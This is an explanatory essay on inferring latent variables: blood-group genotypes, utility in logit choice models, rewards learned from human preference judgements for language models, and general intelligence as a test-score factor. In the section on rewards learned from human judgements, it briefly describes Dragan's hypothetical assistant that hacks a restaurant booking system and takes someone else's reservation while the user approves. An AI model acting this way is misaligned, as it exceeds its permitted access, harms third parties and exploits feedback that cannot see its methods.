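If the theory is right, these should add up to 1, apart from sampling error. Mendes-Correa, a critic of the theory, made an objection implying that the sum would be 1 whatever the data. Landsteiner and Levine (1928) replied in *On the Inheritance of Agglutinogens of Human Blood Demonstrable by Immune Agglutinins* that this is obviously false. The two-gene column of the table shows that they were right, since its proportions give 0.27 + 0.08 + 0.67 = 1.02. The discrepancy of 0.02 corresponds to having two-thirds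 more people of type AB.

### From a blood type to a genotype

With the frequencies settled, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each genotype for an individual. For a type A person, the probability of carrying two A variants is

p² / (p² + 2pr) = 0.0729 / 0.4239 ≈ 17%

The blood types of a person's children can change this probability. If a type A person and a type O partner have a type O child, the type A parent must carry an O variant, so the probability of two A variants falls to zero. If they instead have five children, all of type A, the probability rises to about 87%, because a parent with one A and one O variant has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing on A to all five. The genotype is a fact about this particular person and affects the person's children, whatever genotypes the rest of the population has.

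The 17% figure depends on the assumption of random mating. Six genotypes have five freely varying frequencies, but four blood types have only three, so the counts alone are compatible with every type A person carrying two A variants, or with none carrying two. Random mating reduces the five unknowns to two, which makes the frequencies identifiable.

A good fit supports only the assumption that a child's two copies of the gene behave like independent draws, which is all the derivation needs. It is not evidence that people mate at random, though the geneticist Lionel Penrose treated it as such in 1934. In *Pseudo-Random Mating with Multiple Alleles*, Stark (2021) constructs a table of matings that are far from random yet produce children with exactly the genotype frequencies that random mating would give.

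### Counts from populations

Penrose also reported, in a passage that Stark quotes, that Laurence Snyder had found that practically every large sample agreed with Bernstein's theory. Wiener, Lederer and Polayes (1929), in *Studies in Isohemagglutination*, called the theory the most satisfactory available and blamed the apparent exceptions partly on faulty technique, small samples and errors in computation.

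Figures that Stark takes from a later textbook by Penrose illustrate the agreement. Per thousand people, 436 are type O, 446 type A, 85 type B and 33 type AB. The three square-root calculations give p + q + r = 0.999. Given the total number of people with each substance, the one-gene theory predicts 34 people of type AB and the two-gene theory predicts 57, compared with the 33 observed. Stark does not give the sample size, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a formal test.

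*Studies on the Heredity of the Human Blood Groups II*, by Wiener, Gordon and Cohen, reports a larger set of counts. Between 1929 and 1952, their laboratory tested 1,590 families with 3,398 children, of whom 133 were type AB. Given the children's totals for A and B, the expected number of AB children is about 152 under the one-gene theory and about 254 under the two-gene theory. The comparison is rough because siblings are not independent draws from a population, but the two-gene figure is nearly double the observed count.

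### Children of AB parents

Families allow a sharper test that doesn't require random mating. Landsteiner and Levine point out that the two theories disagree about which blood types children can have only when a parent is type AB. On Bernstein's theory, an AB parent has one A and one B and must pass on one of them, so they can never have a type O child. If the other parent is type O, a type AB child is impossible too. On the two-gene theory, an AB parent may be AaBb and can pass on a and b together, or A and B together, so both kinds of children are possible.

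Wiener and colleagues tested 135 children who had one AB parent and one O parent. With the gene frequencies used in the table above, the two-gene theory predicts about 27 type O children and 41 type AB children, but none of the children had either type. Of all 336 children with at least one AB parent, only one was type O, which Wiener and colleagues attributed to illegitimacy.

Bernstein's theory predicts equal numbers of type A and type B children, but of the 135 children, 49 were type A and 86 were type B. Wiener and colleagues judged the difference insignificant. That seems generous, because if the two types were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 500 samples of 135 children. The result doesn't support the two-gene theory either, since that theory predicts slightly more type A children than type B and still has to explain the missing O and AB children.

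The appeal to illegitimacy deserves some suspicion, because it could save any theory of inheritance. Landsteiner and Levine left three families out of their tables because a child had A or B when neither parent had it. In another of their families, an AB father and an O mother had two type O children, three type A and one type B. On its own, this family favoured the older theory, and the mother refused to be tested again.

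Comparing the exceptions with those in families where the theories make the same prediction is a reasonable safeguard. Under both theories, two type O parents cannot have a type A child, but Wiener and colleagues found one such child among 633. Illegitimacy at a similar rate could easily explain one exception among the 336 children of AB parents, but not dozens.

Landsteiner and Levine were similarly disciplined in studying two other blood substances, M and N. They found no blood that lacked both in more than 1,200 samples, although they would have expected about 60 such samples if the genes were independent. This suggested a single gene with two variants, M and N, so that everybody has at least one of the substances. But five children did not fit this explanation. Landsteiner and Levine thought it "hazardous" to call all five illegitimate, partly because so few children in their study broke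 the established rule for A and B, and they left the question open.

Population counts and family studies could not exclude every alternative to Bernstein's theory. Two genes might lie so close together on a chromosome that parents always pass them on as a block. If the only blocks in the population were Ab, aB and ab, they would behave exactly like Bernstein's A, B and O. Bauer proposed a looser version in 1928, in which the blocks sometimes break up, and three years later Snyder (1931) was still arguing against linkage. Bauer's version can be tested, because a parent with neither an AB nor an ab block would sometimes pass one on. If the blocks never break up, the two genes would be inherited just as a single gene is, so choosing between these explanations required another kind of evidence.

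### Reading the gene

Biochemists found that people with type A or type B blood have an enzyme that adds a sugar to a substance called H on the surface of their cells. The type A enzyme turns H into A, and the type B enzyme turns it into B. In 1990, Yamamoto, Clausen, White and colleagues identified the gene for these enzymes and described its variants in *Molecular genetic basis of the histo-blood group ABO system*. The A and B variants differ by a few letters of DNA, which change four amino acids in the enzyme. The O variant they examined is missing one letter, so the cell makes a very different protein that can't modify H.

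This explains what Bernstein had only inferred. A and B are versions of one gene. OMIM's catalogue entry *ABO Glycosyltransferase* places it on chromosome 9. A and B dominate O because one working copy supplies enough enzyme, and a person with both A and B makes both enzymes. A laboratory can now distinguish a person with two A variants from one with A and O by reading their DNA. Reading DNA also takes instruments and inference, but it doesn't rely on clumping, random mating or the blood groups of anyone's children.

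### What geneticists had to revise

Bernstein was right about the single gene, but it has more variants than he proposed. Type A blood comes in at least two forms, A₁ and A₂. Treating them as separate variants gives ten genotypes instead of six. Ordinary tests could miss A₂, which reacts more weakly, especially in people who also had B. Wiener and colleagues describe two men whom laboratories had typed as B and wrongly excluded as the fathers of type A children with type O mothers. Wiener and colleagues retested both men and found that they were A₂B.

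Blood group frequencies also led researchers to a B variant. *Imbalance of blood group A subtypes* reports more A₂B blood among over 15,000 residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than the inheritance of A₁ and A₂ could explain. Earlier work had shown that some blood classified as A₂B contained the A₁ enzyme and an unusually active B enzyme, and researchers found the same kind of B variant in the Japanese samples. The active B enzyme presumably uses up H that the A₁ enzyme would have turned into A, which makes A₁ look like A₂.

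By 2001, when the review *Polymorphism and recombination events at the ABO locus* was published, geneticists knew of many more variants, including several inactive ones that all count as O. "A", "B" and "O" have therefore become names for groups of DNA sequences with similar effects. Bernstein's variable still works well as a description at that level, much as "infection" accurately describes patients who carry different strains of a bacterium.

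Even the rule about AB parents has exceptions. In rare people with cis-AB, one copy of the gene makes an enzyme that produces both substances. If the other copy is O, the person tests as AB but can pass on O. People with the Bombay blood group, first found in 1952, can't make H. They test as type O even if they carry a working A or B variant, because the enzyme has nothing to act on. A separate gene controls H, so a complete account of the ABO types needs two genes, though not the two that von Dungern and Hirszfeld proposed.

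These conditions show that an AB parent can have a biological child of type O. Cis-AB is unlikely to explain the family with the AB father, because a cis-AB father and a type O mother would normally have only AB and O children, and this couple also had children of types A and B. The Bombay group could produce that mixture, but it is so rare that a laboratory error or a different father is more likely.

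### Why the interpretation held up

People relied on the genotype before 1990. Wiener and colleagues say that when they wrote, courts had been using the four blood types in paternity disputes for more than three decades. A court that excluded a man as a father was reasoning about genotypes it couldn't observe, and the five checks set out earlier help to explain why this was usually safe.

Mendelian theory had already given the word "genotype" a meaning, so no one had to look at fitted numbers and think of a name for them. A man who was AO had received A from one parent and O from the other, and would pass each to about half of his children. The genotypes of the two-gene theory were just as easy to understand, but they turned out not to exist. Clear meanings let researchers work out what evidence would count against each theory, but did not show which theory was true.

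The theories could then be disproved, and one of them was. The model of fever and rash fits any table of two symptoms, so no such table could disprove it. Bernstein's theory required the frequencies of the four blood types to satisfy an equation. It also implied that an AB parent could not have an O child, except in circumstances that nobody knew about at the time.

Geneticists could also infer the genotype from evidence other than the original counts. Family studies provided such evidence within a few years, and DNA provided better evidence 66 years after Bernstein's paper. The DNA evidence mattered most for testing the alternative in which two genes are always inherited together, because that model fit the counts equally well and more counts couldn't have distinguished the two.

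Few latent variables have all of these advantages. Campylobacter infection had a clear prior meaning but no independent check. Hull's equation for habit strength could fail to fit, but he had no other way to find the state of the nervous system that the term might name. A discovered variable has no prior meaning, so people who interpret it can rely only on the other two kinds of support. Often they have neither a theory that rules out certain observations nor anything like a gene to sequence.

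## Utility inferred from people's choices

Economists, like the geneticists who studied blood groups, define their latent variable before they fit a model. The utility of an option is how much a person values it, and the model assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility. But economists record only choices, and they can't later observe utility directly, as geneticists could by sequencing a gene. Calling the variable "utility" also encourages people to draw conclusions about more than choices. For example, a planner who has estimated the utility of a bus service may want to say how much passengers would gain from a faster one, as well as how many people would ride it.

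### What choices can settle

The usual model splits the utility of option i into two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

The analyst calculates Vᵢ from recorded attributes, such as price and travel time, and εᵢ covers everything else. According to the EPFL lecture slides *Choice theory*, εᵢ includes unobserved attributes, unobserved differences in taste, and measurement errors. The randomness therefore reflects the analyst's ignorance, and the people choosing may know exactly what they want.

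If the ε terms are independent and all follow a particular bell-like distribution with a long right tail, the probability that a person chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ), summed over all the options

This is the logit model. With two options, each has a 50% probability of being chosen when their values of V are equal, and the option with the higher V has a 73% probability when the difference is 1.

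Only the differences between the V values affect the predicted choices, because adding 100 to every V multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which cancels. Someone with values of 1 and 0 behaves exactly like someone with values of 101 and 100, so we can't use the model to show that the second person gets more out of both options.

Even the size of a difference in utility is ambiguous, because it depends on how noisy the choices are. *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of ε as π²/(6μ²), so a larger μ means less noise. The formula for choice probabilities then uses μV in place of V, and the data determine only that product. A difference of 1 with μ = 2 and a difference of 2 with μ = 1 both give the better option an 88% chance of being chosen. Analysts usually set μ to 1 by convention. If the coefficient for travel time is twice as large in one city as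 in another, people in the first city may care twice as much about time, or the unrecorded influences on their choices may be half as large.

Ratios within one model avoid this problem because μ cancels. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire fitted a logit model to 2,544 choices among airline itineraries. Being an hour early lowered V by 0.150, and for men on non-stop flights an extra inch of leg room raised it by 0.097. For these men, about an inch and a half of extra leg room therefore made up for being an hour early, whatever the unit of utility.

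### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose that a car and a bus take equally long to reach the city centre, and that travel time is the only attribute in V. The logit model predicts that half of commuters will drive and half will take the bus, and suppose that they do. The bus company then paints half of its buses red and the other half blue. The model now has three options with equal V and predicts a share of one third for each, so the predicted share of bus passengers rises from 50% to 67%. More plausibly, drivers would keep driving, which would give shares of one half for the car and one quarter for each colour of bus.

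TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* shows where the prediction comes from. In the logit model, the ratio of two probabilities is

P(i) / P(j) = exp(Vᵢ) / exp(Vⱼ)

In a multinomial logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on any third option. If commuters were evenly split between the car and a red bus, those who still use either one must remain evenly split when a blue bus is added, so the blue bus must take passengers from both in equal proportion.

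Bierlaire traces the mistake to the ε terms. The analyst left fares, comfort, convenience and frequency of service out of V, so they went into ε. These factors are the same for the red and blue buses, but the logit model treats the two buses' ε terms as independent. The campylobacter model had a similar flaw because it treated the errors of three immune tests on the same sample as independent.

The nested logit model groups the buses together and lets their ε terms correlate. The probability of driving becomes

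P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2ˢ)

where s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the ε terms are independent and the answer is one third. As s approaches 0, the two buses become the same option in all but name, and the answer approaches one half. The analyst has to estimate s from choices. In the airline data, Bierlaire grouped the two kinds of one-stop itinerary together and estimated s at 0.546, which implies a correlation of about 0.70 between their utilities. A statistical test clearly rejected the plain logit model. In the nested model, an hour is worth about 1.4 inches of leg room instead of 1.5, so even the ratios depend somewhat on which model the analyst uses.

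Before the painting, both models fit the commuters' choices perfectly, and economists would call the latent variable in each "utility". Researchers can distinguish the models only by testing them in a new situation.

### When the model leaves something out

Steinhardt remarks that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. He is criticising a common two-step procedure, in which the analyst fits a model to people's choices and recorded circumstances, then uses the fitted parameters to infer each person's probable utilities. If the model is well-specified, this gives the right distribution of utilities once there are enough data. A mis-specified model may still predict well, but the utilities inferred from it need not match what anybody wants.

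In Steinhardt's example, a shop's customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. For illustration, suppose the utility of a cold drink is 2 higher than that of a hot one on warm days and 2 lower on cool days, and that warm and cool days are equally common. In the logit model, 88% of customers then buy cold drinks on warm days and 12% on cool days, which averages to 50% overall.

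Steinhardt lists three ways the estimates may go wrong. The model may move the two utilities closer together, here until they are equal, so that customers look indifferent when they never are. It may spread out the distribution of utilities, which may lead the analyst to conclude that half the customers love cold drinks and half dislike them, although they all have the same tastes. Or it may attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that happened to correlate with it. If most of the warm days fell on weekends, the analyst will wrongly conclude that customers prefer cold drinks on weekends. A shopkeeper who relied on the first model in a heatwave would expect cold drinks to make up half of sales instead of 88%.

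This is different from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data. More data fixes overfitting, but another million purchases from the same mix of days would only make the 50% figure more precise. Steinhardt's example of a correlation between margarine consumption and divorce blurs the distinction because, as a reader pointed out in the comments, that correlation looks like a coincidence that more data would remove.

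The error matters most when people want to change something. Steinhardt gives the example of timber auctions, whose designers need to know the bidders' utility functions to predict bids under different rules. He proposes calling a latent variable's value good if it leads to good predictions in a wide range of possible situations, including interventions, and not only in situations like those in the data. Any feature of a utility function that would affect a choice in one of those situations would then have to be right. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model to meet this standard, since nobody observes most of the situations.

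Several readers disagreed with him. One blamed the data, arguing that even a well-specified model can get its latent variables wrong if there is too little data, and that a mis-specified one fails only when the data are not rich enough. Recording the temperature would repair the drinks model, but somebody would first have to suspect that temperature matters, and the 50% total doesn't show that it does. Another reader thought a sufficiently capable learner would stop fitting a straight line to a curve and try other models until one seemed well-specified. A third doubted that any model of a person could be well-specified unless it included every neuron.

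A reader also objected that reasoning about counterfactual situations does not get around mis-specification, because predictions about those situations are often what people want in the first place, and a wrong model is one reason they fail to get them. This seems right, since Steinhardt has given a standard for judging latent variables but no way of finding them. The same reader noted that good predictions across many situations do not establish a cause. For example, the eye colours of two siblings predict each other very reliably, but neither causes the other. This is a fair warning against relying on observation alone, although Steinhardt's range of situations includes interventions, and changing one sibling's eye colour would not change the other's.

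### Goals and ways of pursuing them

For utility, even perfect predictions in every possible situation would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two latent variables. The reward function R states how good each action is in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which states what the person does in every situation:

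p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows π completely, so that watching the person any longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer still can't work out R. Any reward function at all fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Three of the possible explanations are especially crude:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
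- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A commuter who takes the faster of two routes every morning may want to arrive early, but she may also want to arrive late and be bad at choosing routes. The logit model has the same ambiguity because choices determine only the product μV, where V is utility and μ is a scale parameter. Reversing the signs of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Analysts therefore require μ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Few would dispute that assumption, but it does not come from the choice data. Asking the commuter what she wants does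 not resolve the ambiguity either, because answering is also an action, and a model in which she acts against her preferences can have her misreport them too.

Other ambiguities about rewards are milder. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the order of preferences, and an observer can resolve some other uncertainty by watching a rational person in more environments. But more environments do not help with the mirror image, because it predicts the same behaviour as the original in every situation. For the same reason, it passes Steinhardt's test as easily as the original does.

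Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the original. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The crude explanations are even simpler, since each is little more than π with a few added instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than π itself, because any program that generates a planner and a reward function can generate π with one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function.

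Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how long a program is. In a contrived language, the right explanation could have the shortest program. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, and rely partly on intuition to decide which languages qualify. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the crude ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about the mirror image does not depend on the conjecture.

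Mistakes in the inferred reward can be serious for anyone who acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. If every reward function fits the behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out.

However, people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Bernstein's theory of blood groups also relied on assumptions, but an AB parent with a type O child would have counted against it. No behaviour could count in the same way against the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want. Other evidence, such as evidence about how the brain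 arrives at a choice, might count against it, but the theorem does not cover such evidence.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers of language models face this problem because they train the models partly on a reward inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a widely used model of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit model with two options. Here too, the choices identify only differences in reward.

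The harm done by a wrong model of people depends on the kind of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that assumes the wrong amount of noise in a person's behaviour. The learner then infers the true reward multiplied by a constant, which is harmless for most purposes. The method does not cover people who never make mistakes, because their choices reveal which option is better but not by how much.

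Matters are worse if the noise varies from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that the log odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is any tendency to favour one answer regardless of its merits. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice.

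Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of the scale in that example, people choose as follows:

| Comparison | True difference | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right every time, yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because it has to give each answer a single score. B's score has to be far above C's, while A's can't be, and the best fit predicts that B beats A in 53% of comparisons. Collecting more votes would not change the ranking.

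In this example, an analyst could notice that something was wrong. If single scores lay behind the first and third rows, A would beat C 92% of the time. Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The filtered data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistencies that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Xing also notes that pooling votes from different people and different questions could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

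A good fit would not have shown that the scores measure only reward. If everyone slightly favours concise answers, the votes can be perfectly consistent, and the fitted scores will include the effect of that tendency. Xing proves that without further restrictions, choices alone can't separate reward, attention and such tendencies, however many are collected.

Response times may help researchers infer utility. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles differs from having preferences, so this only suggests what response times might reveal about utility.

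*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the noise parameter with the expected reliability of each judgement, so it needs a way to estimate that reliability. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferred rewards can be highly sensitive to errors in the model of behaviour. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known and learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. This supplies some of the evidence that choices alone don't provide, provided that people behave in much the same way when the rewards are unknown. Their behaviour may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error assumed a fixed way of behaving, whereas people are often still learning.

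Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, thinks that being cautious and tracking uncertainty about the reward helps a learner avoid the worst mistakes when the reward is merely correlated with what people want, but not when their feedback is systematically biased. She imagines an assistant that can't get a table at a full restaurant, so it hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user approves because they see only that they have a table.

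### Whether utility is in the mind

Some economists would say that the trouble comes from expecting too much of the word "utility". On the behaviourist view, which applies operationalism to economics, a utility function is a numerical description of a person's choices. Saying that tea has more utility than coffee for someone means that they choose tea when they could have coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann call the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference the most explicit attempt to derive preferences from behaviour by assuming that people are rational.

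Behaviourism rules out the commuter's mirror image. If her utility is whatever her choices maximise, she can't be maximising it badly, and there is no further fact about whether she secretly wants to be late. Economists also don't need a theory of the mind to use the logit model, and they can test its predictions with more choices. A bus company may need only a number that summarises choices to forecast how many people will ride.

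Mentalists think that preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx takes this view of values in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). In one of his examples, Ben picks up a can of anchovies in a shop. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. A mentalist can say that in the second case Ben made a mistake. If Ben then reads the label and puts the can back, a behaviourist can accommodate the new choice by treating the labelled and unlabelled cans as different options, but a mentalist could have predicted it. The example also shows that people care about things they infer rather than see, such as the contents of a can, so their values depend on latent variables of their own.

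In another of De Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can rank being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it can't represent that she wants the first for the sake of the second. Someone who knew her reason would expect her to stop wanting the vaccine if she learned it didn't work, but someone who knew only the ranking would have no grounds to expect this. De Font-Reaulx thinks such connections explain how people can predict preferences that nobody has displayed. For example, he is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, though he has never seen the stranger near one.

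De Font-Reaulx also says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that brains compute expected values. If so, the behaviourist is wrong to think that there is nothing behind the choices. But the number an economist fits still might not be the number the brain computes. De Font-Reaulx warns that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour may mistake the total value of an outcome, including the value of what it leads to, for the more basic reward that the brain uses to calculate that total.

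The buses are a problem for both sides. Predicting shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter assumes that passengers don't care about the colour of a bus, which sounds like a claim about their minds. A behaviourist can reply that passengers' other choices support the same prediction, since the nested logit model uses choices to estimate how similar two options are. That reply may be good enough for forecasting, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to help Ben, because a helper who equates his utility with his choice will keep buying him anchovies.

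## General intelligence as a factor of test scores

Psychologists inferred general intelligence from patterns in data, whereas economists define utility before they look at anyone's choices. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single latent variable, which he named general intelligence, or g, influenced all their marks. The word "intelligence" was already familiar, but Spearman's evidence for the variable was the correlations between marks, and researchers have argued ever since about how to interpret them.

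### Spearman's model

Spearman's model is factor analysis with a single factor, g. Each test has a loading λⱼ and a specific part eⱼ:

xⱼ = λⱼ g + eⱼ

Suppose that g and every test have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the specific parts eⱼ have no correlation with g or with each other. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, derives what follows for a pair of tests. Their correlation is the average of x₁x₂, and multiplying out the two equations gives λ₁λ₂g² plus terms that contain e₁ or e₂. Those terms average to zero and g² averages to 1, which leaves

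r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

So the correlation of two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have these correlations:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

A psychologist sees the correlations and not the loadings, but can still check the model, because the correlations must satisfy

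r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

Each of these products equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. In the example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Statisticians call this equality the tetrad equation. Most sets of six correlations violate it, so the test scores could have refuted Spearman's theory, much as blood type frequencies could have refuted Bernstein's.

Spearman found that the school marks he studied roughly satisfied the equation and concluded that g must exist. Shalizi calls this a fallacy, because other models imply the same equation. The equation also failed when Spearman included marks for music, and he responded that musical ability did not depend on g. Larger and more varied batteries of tests later produced violations too large to be due to chance. Psychologists, above all Louis Thurstone, then added more factors. They now usually use g to mean the factor that accounts for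 most of the correlations, or the one at the top of a hierarchy of factors.

### What positive correlations guarantee

A general factor in this looser sense is hard to avoid. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) proves that if all the tests in a factor model correlate positively, an analyst can always choose the axes so that every test loads positively on the largest factor.

The share of variance that a general factor accounts for is a poor guide to whether one common cause produced the scores. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi drew correlations for five imaginary tests at random, requiring only that they be positive, and generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 56% of the variance, even though the correlations were far from satisfying the tetrad equation (r₁₂ × r₃₄ is 0.33 and r₁₃ × r₂₄ is 0.17). Over a thousand repetitions, the average share was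 47%, compared with the third or so that he considers typical for g in real intelligence tests.

Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and this needs explaining. Shalizi suspects that psychologists are partly responsible, because they judge a new intelligence test by how well it correlates with the old ones. When he dropped one of his five imaginary tests, which had a loading of only 0.28, the factor's share of the variance rose from 56% to 68%, although nothing about the imaginary people had changed.

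### A thousand small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, realised by 1914 that the correlations Spearman found could arise without g. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent abilities, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests would then correlate because their selections overlap.

Suppose that there are 1,000 abilities that vary equally from person to person, and that four tests use 640, 490, 360 and 250 of them. A person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it uses. On average, the first two tests share 0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000 = 313.6 abilities. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

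r₁₂ = 313.6 / √(640 × 490) = 313.6 / 560 = 0.56

This is exactly the figure from Spearman's model, and the other five correlations match too. Each test's loading is the square root of the proportion of abilities it uses. But only about 28 of the 1,000 abilities contribute to all four tests, and no ability accounts for more than 0.4% of the variance in any test.

Thomson demonstrated the effect with a deck of cards and 5,220 dice. Shalizi repeated it on a computer with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities, of which 500 formed a pool that the tests could share. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.71). The average share over a thousand repetitions was 29%. In *Factor Models*, Shalizi reports another 200 runs with 50 people each. The p-values were spread almost evenly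 between 0 and 1, as they would be if a single factor had produced the scores. Fifty people is a small sample, but the simulation with 1,000 people also passed the test.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson split general ability into pieces rather than eliminating it. In Thomson's model any bond may contribute to any test, so each bond is itself a small general ability. Tredoux also argues that chance doesn't explain the correlations, because they depend on how many bonds each test uses, and Thomson simply assumed those numbers. Both points seem right. If verbal and numerical tests drew on separate pools of bonds, their scores would not correlate.

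The example supports Tredoux in another way. Suppose a person's capacity is the sum of all 1,000 abilities. Capacity correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the tests no longer correlate among people with equal capacity. Capacity therefore satisfies every equation in Spearman's model. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, develops a similar idea and describes such a capacity as analogous but not equivalent to g.

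Changing a pupil's capacity can have different effects from changing g. If a teacher could raise a pupil's g by one standard deviation, Spearman's model predicts that the pupil's scores on the four tests would rise by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Raising all 1,000 abilities by the same small amount would have the same effect. But training only the 750 abilities that the fourth test doesn't use would also raise capacity, without changing the score on that test. Capacity is a fact about the pupil, but because it is a total, the effect of changing it depends on which abilities change.

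### Abilities that grow together

The hypothesis that separate abilities help each other to develop, mentioned earlier, is called mutualism, and van der Maas and colleagues proposed it in 2006. A good memory may help a child to learn words, for example, and a large vocabulary may make new facts easier to remember. In their model, each ability settles at a level that depends on the child's own resources for it and on the level of the others. With two abilities,

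x₁ = K₁ + m x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the resources and m is the strength of the help. Solving these equations makes x₁ proportional to K₁ + mK₂ and x₂ proportional to K₂ + mK₁. If the resources are independent and vary equally, the correlation of the abilities is

r = 2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.3 the correlation is 0.55, although the two abilities were uncorrelated at the start. If four abilities all help each other equally, their six correlations are equal and the tetrad equation holds exactly.

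The process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway (2016) is closer to Thomson's model. Each test uses several mental processes, but not at random. Attention and working memory play a part in almost every kind of test, while other processes serve only verbal tests or only spatial ones. This would explain why tests of the same kind correlate especially strongly, which the simplest version of Thomson's model can't explain. Shalizi considers this that version's biggest problem, because real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor that Thomson's imaginary ones pass. He also says that if g correlates with anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity, as the overlap theory would predict.

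### Telling the theories apart

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, concluded that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable. They also thought that Thomson's was as plausible biologically, and that it was unclear whether mutualism had any advantage over either. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's and Spearman's models nevertheless offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". Van Bork and colleagues (2017) raise a similar problem for mental disorders, arguing that researchers who look for a general factor behind them shouldn't expect to agree on one structure, because many models are highly similar and the true one may not be a factor model.

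*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) sketches a possible test that uses geometry, rather than correlations, to distinguish a single factor from Thomson's model. If one factor lies behind four tests, then without influences specific to each test and errors, each person's scores would be fixed multiples of the same number, such as 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 times it. Everyone's scores would therefore fall on one line. Thomson's model, with more abilities than tests, does not restrict the expected scores in this way. However, specific influences and errors scatter real scores around the line.

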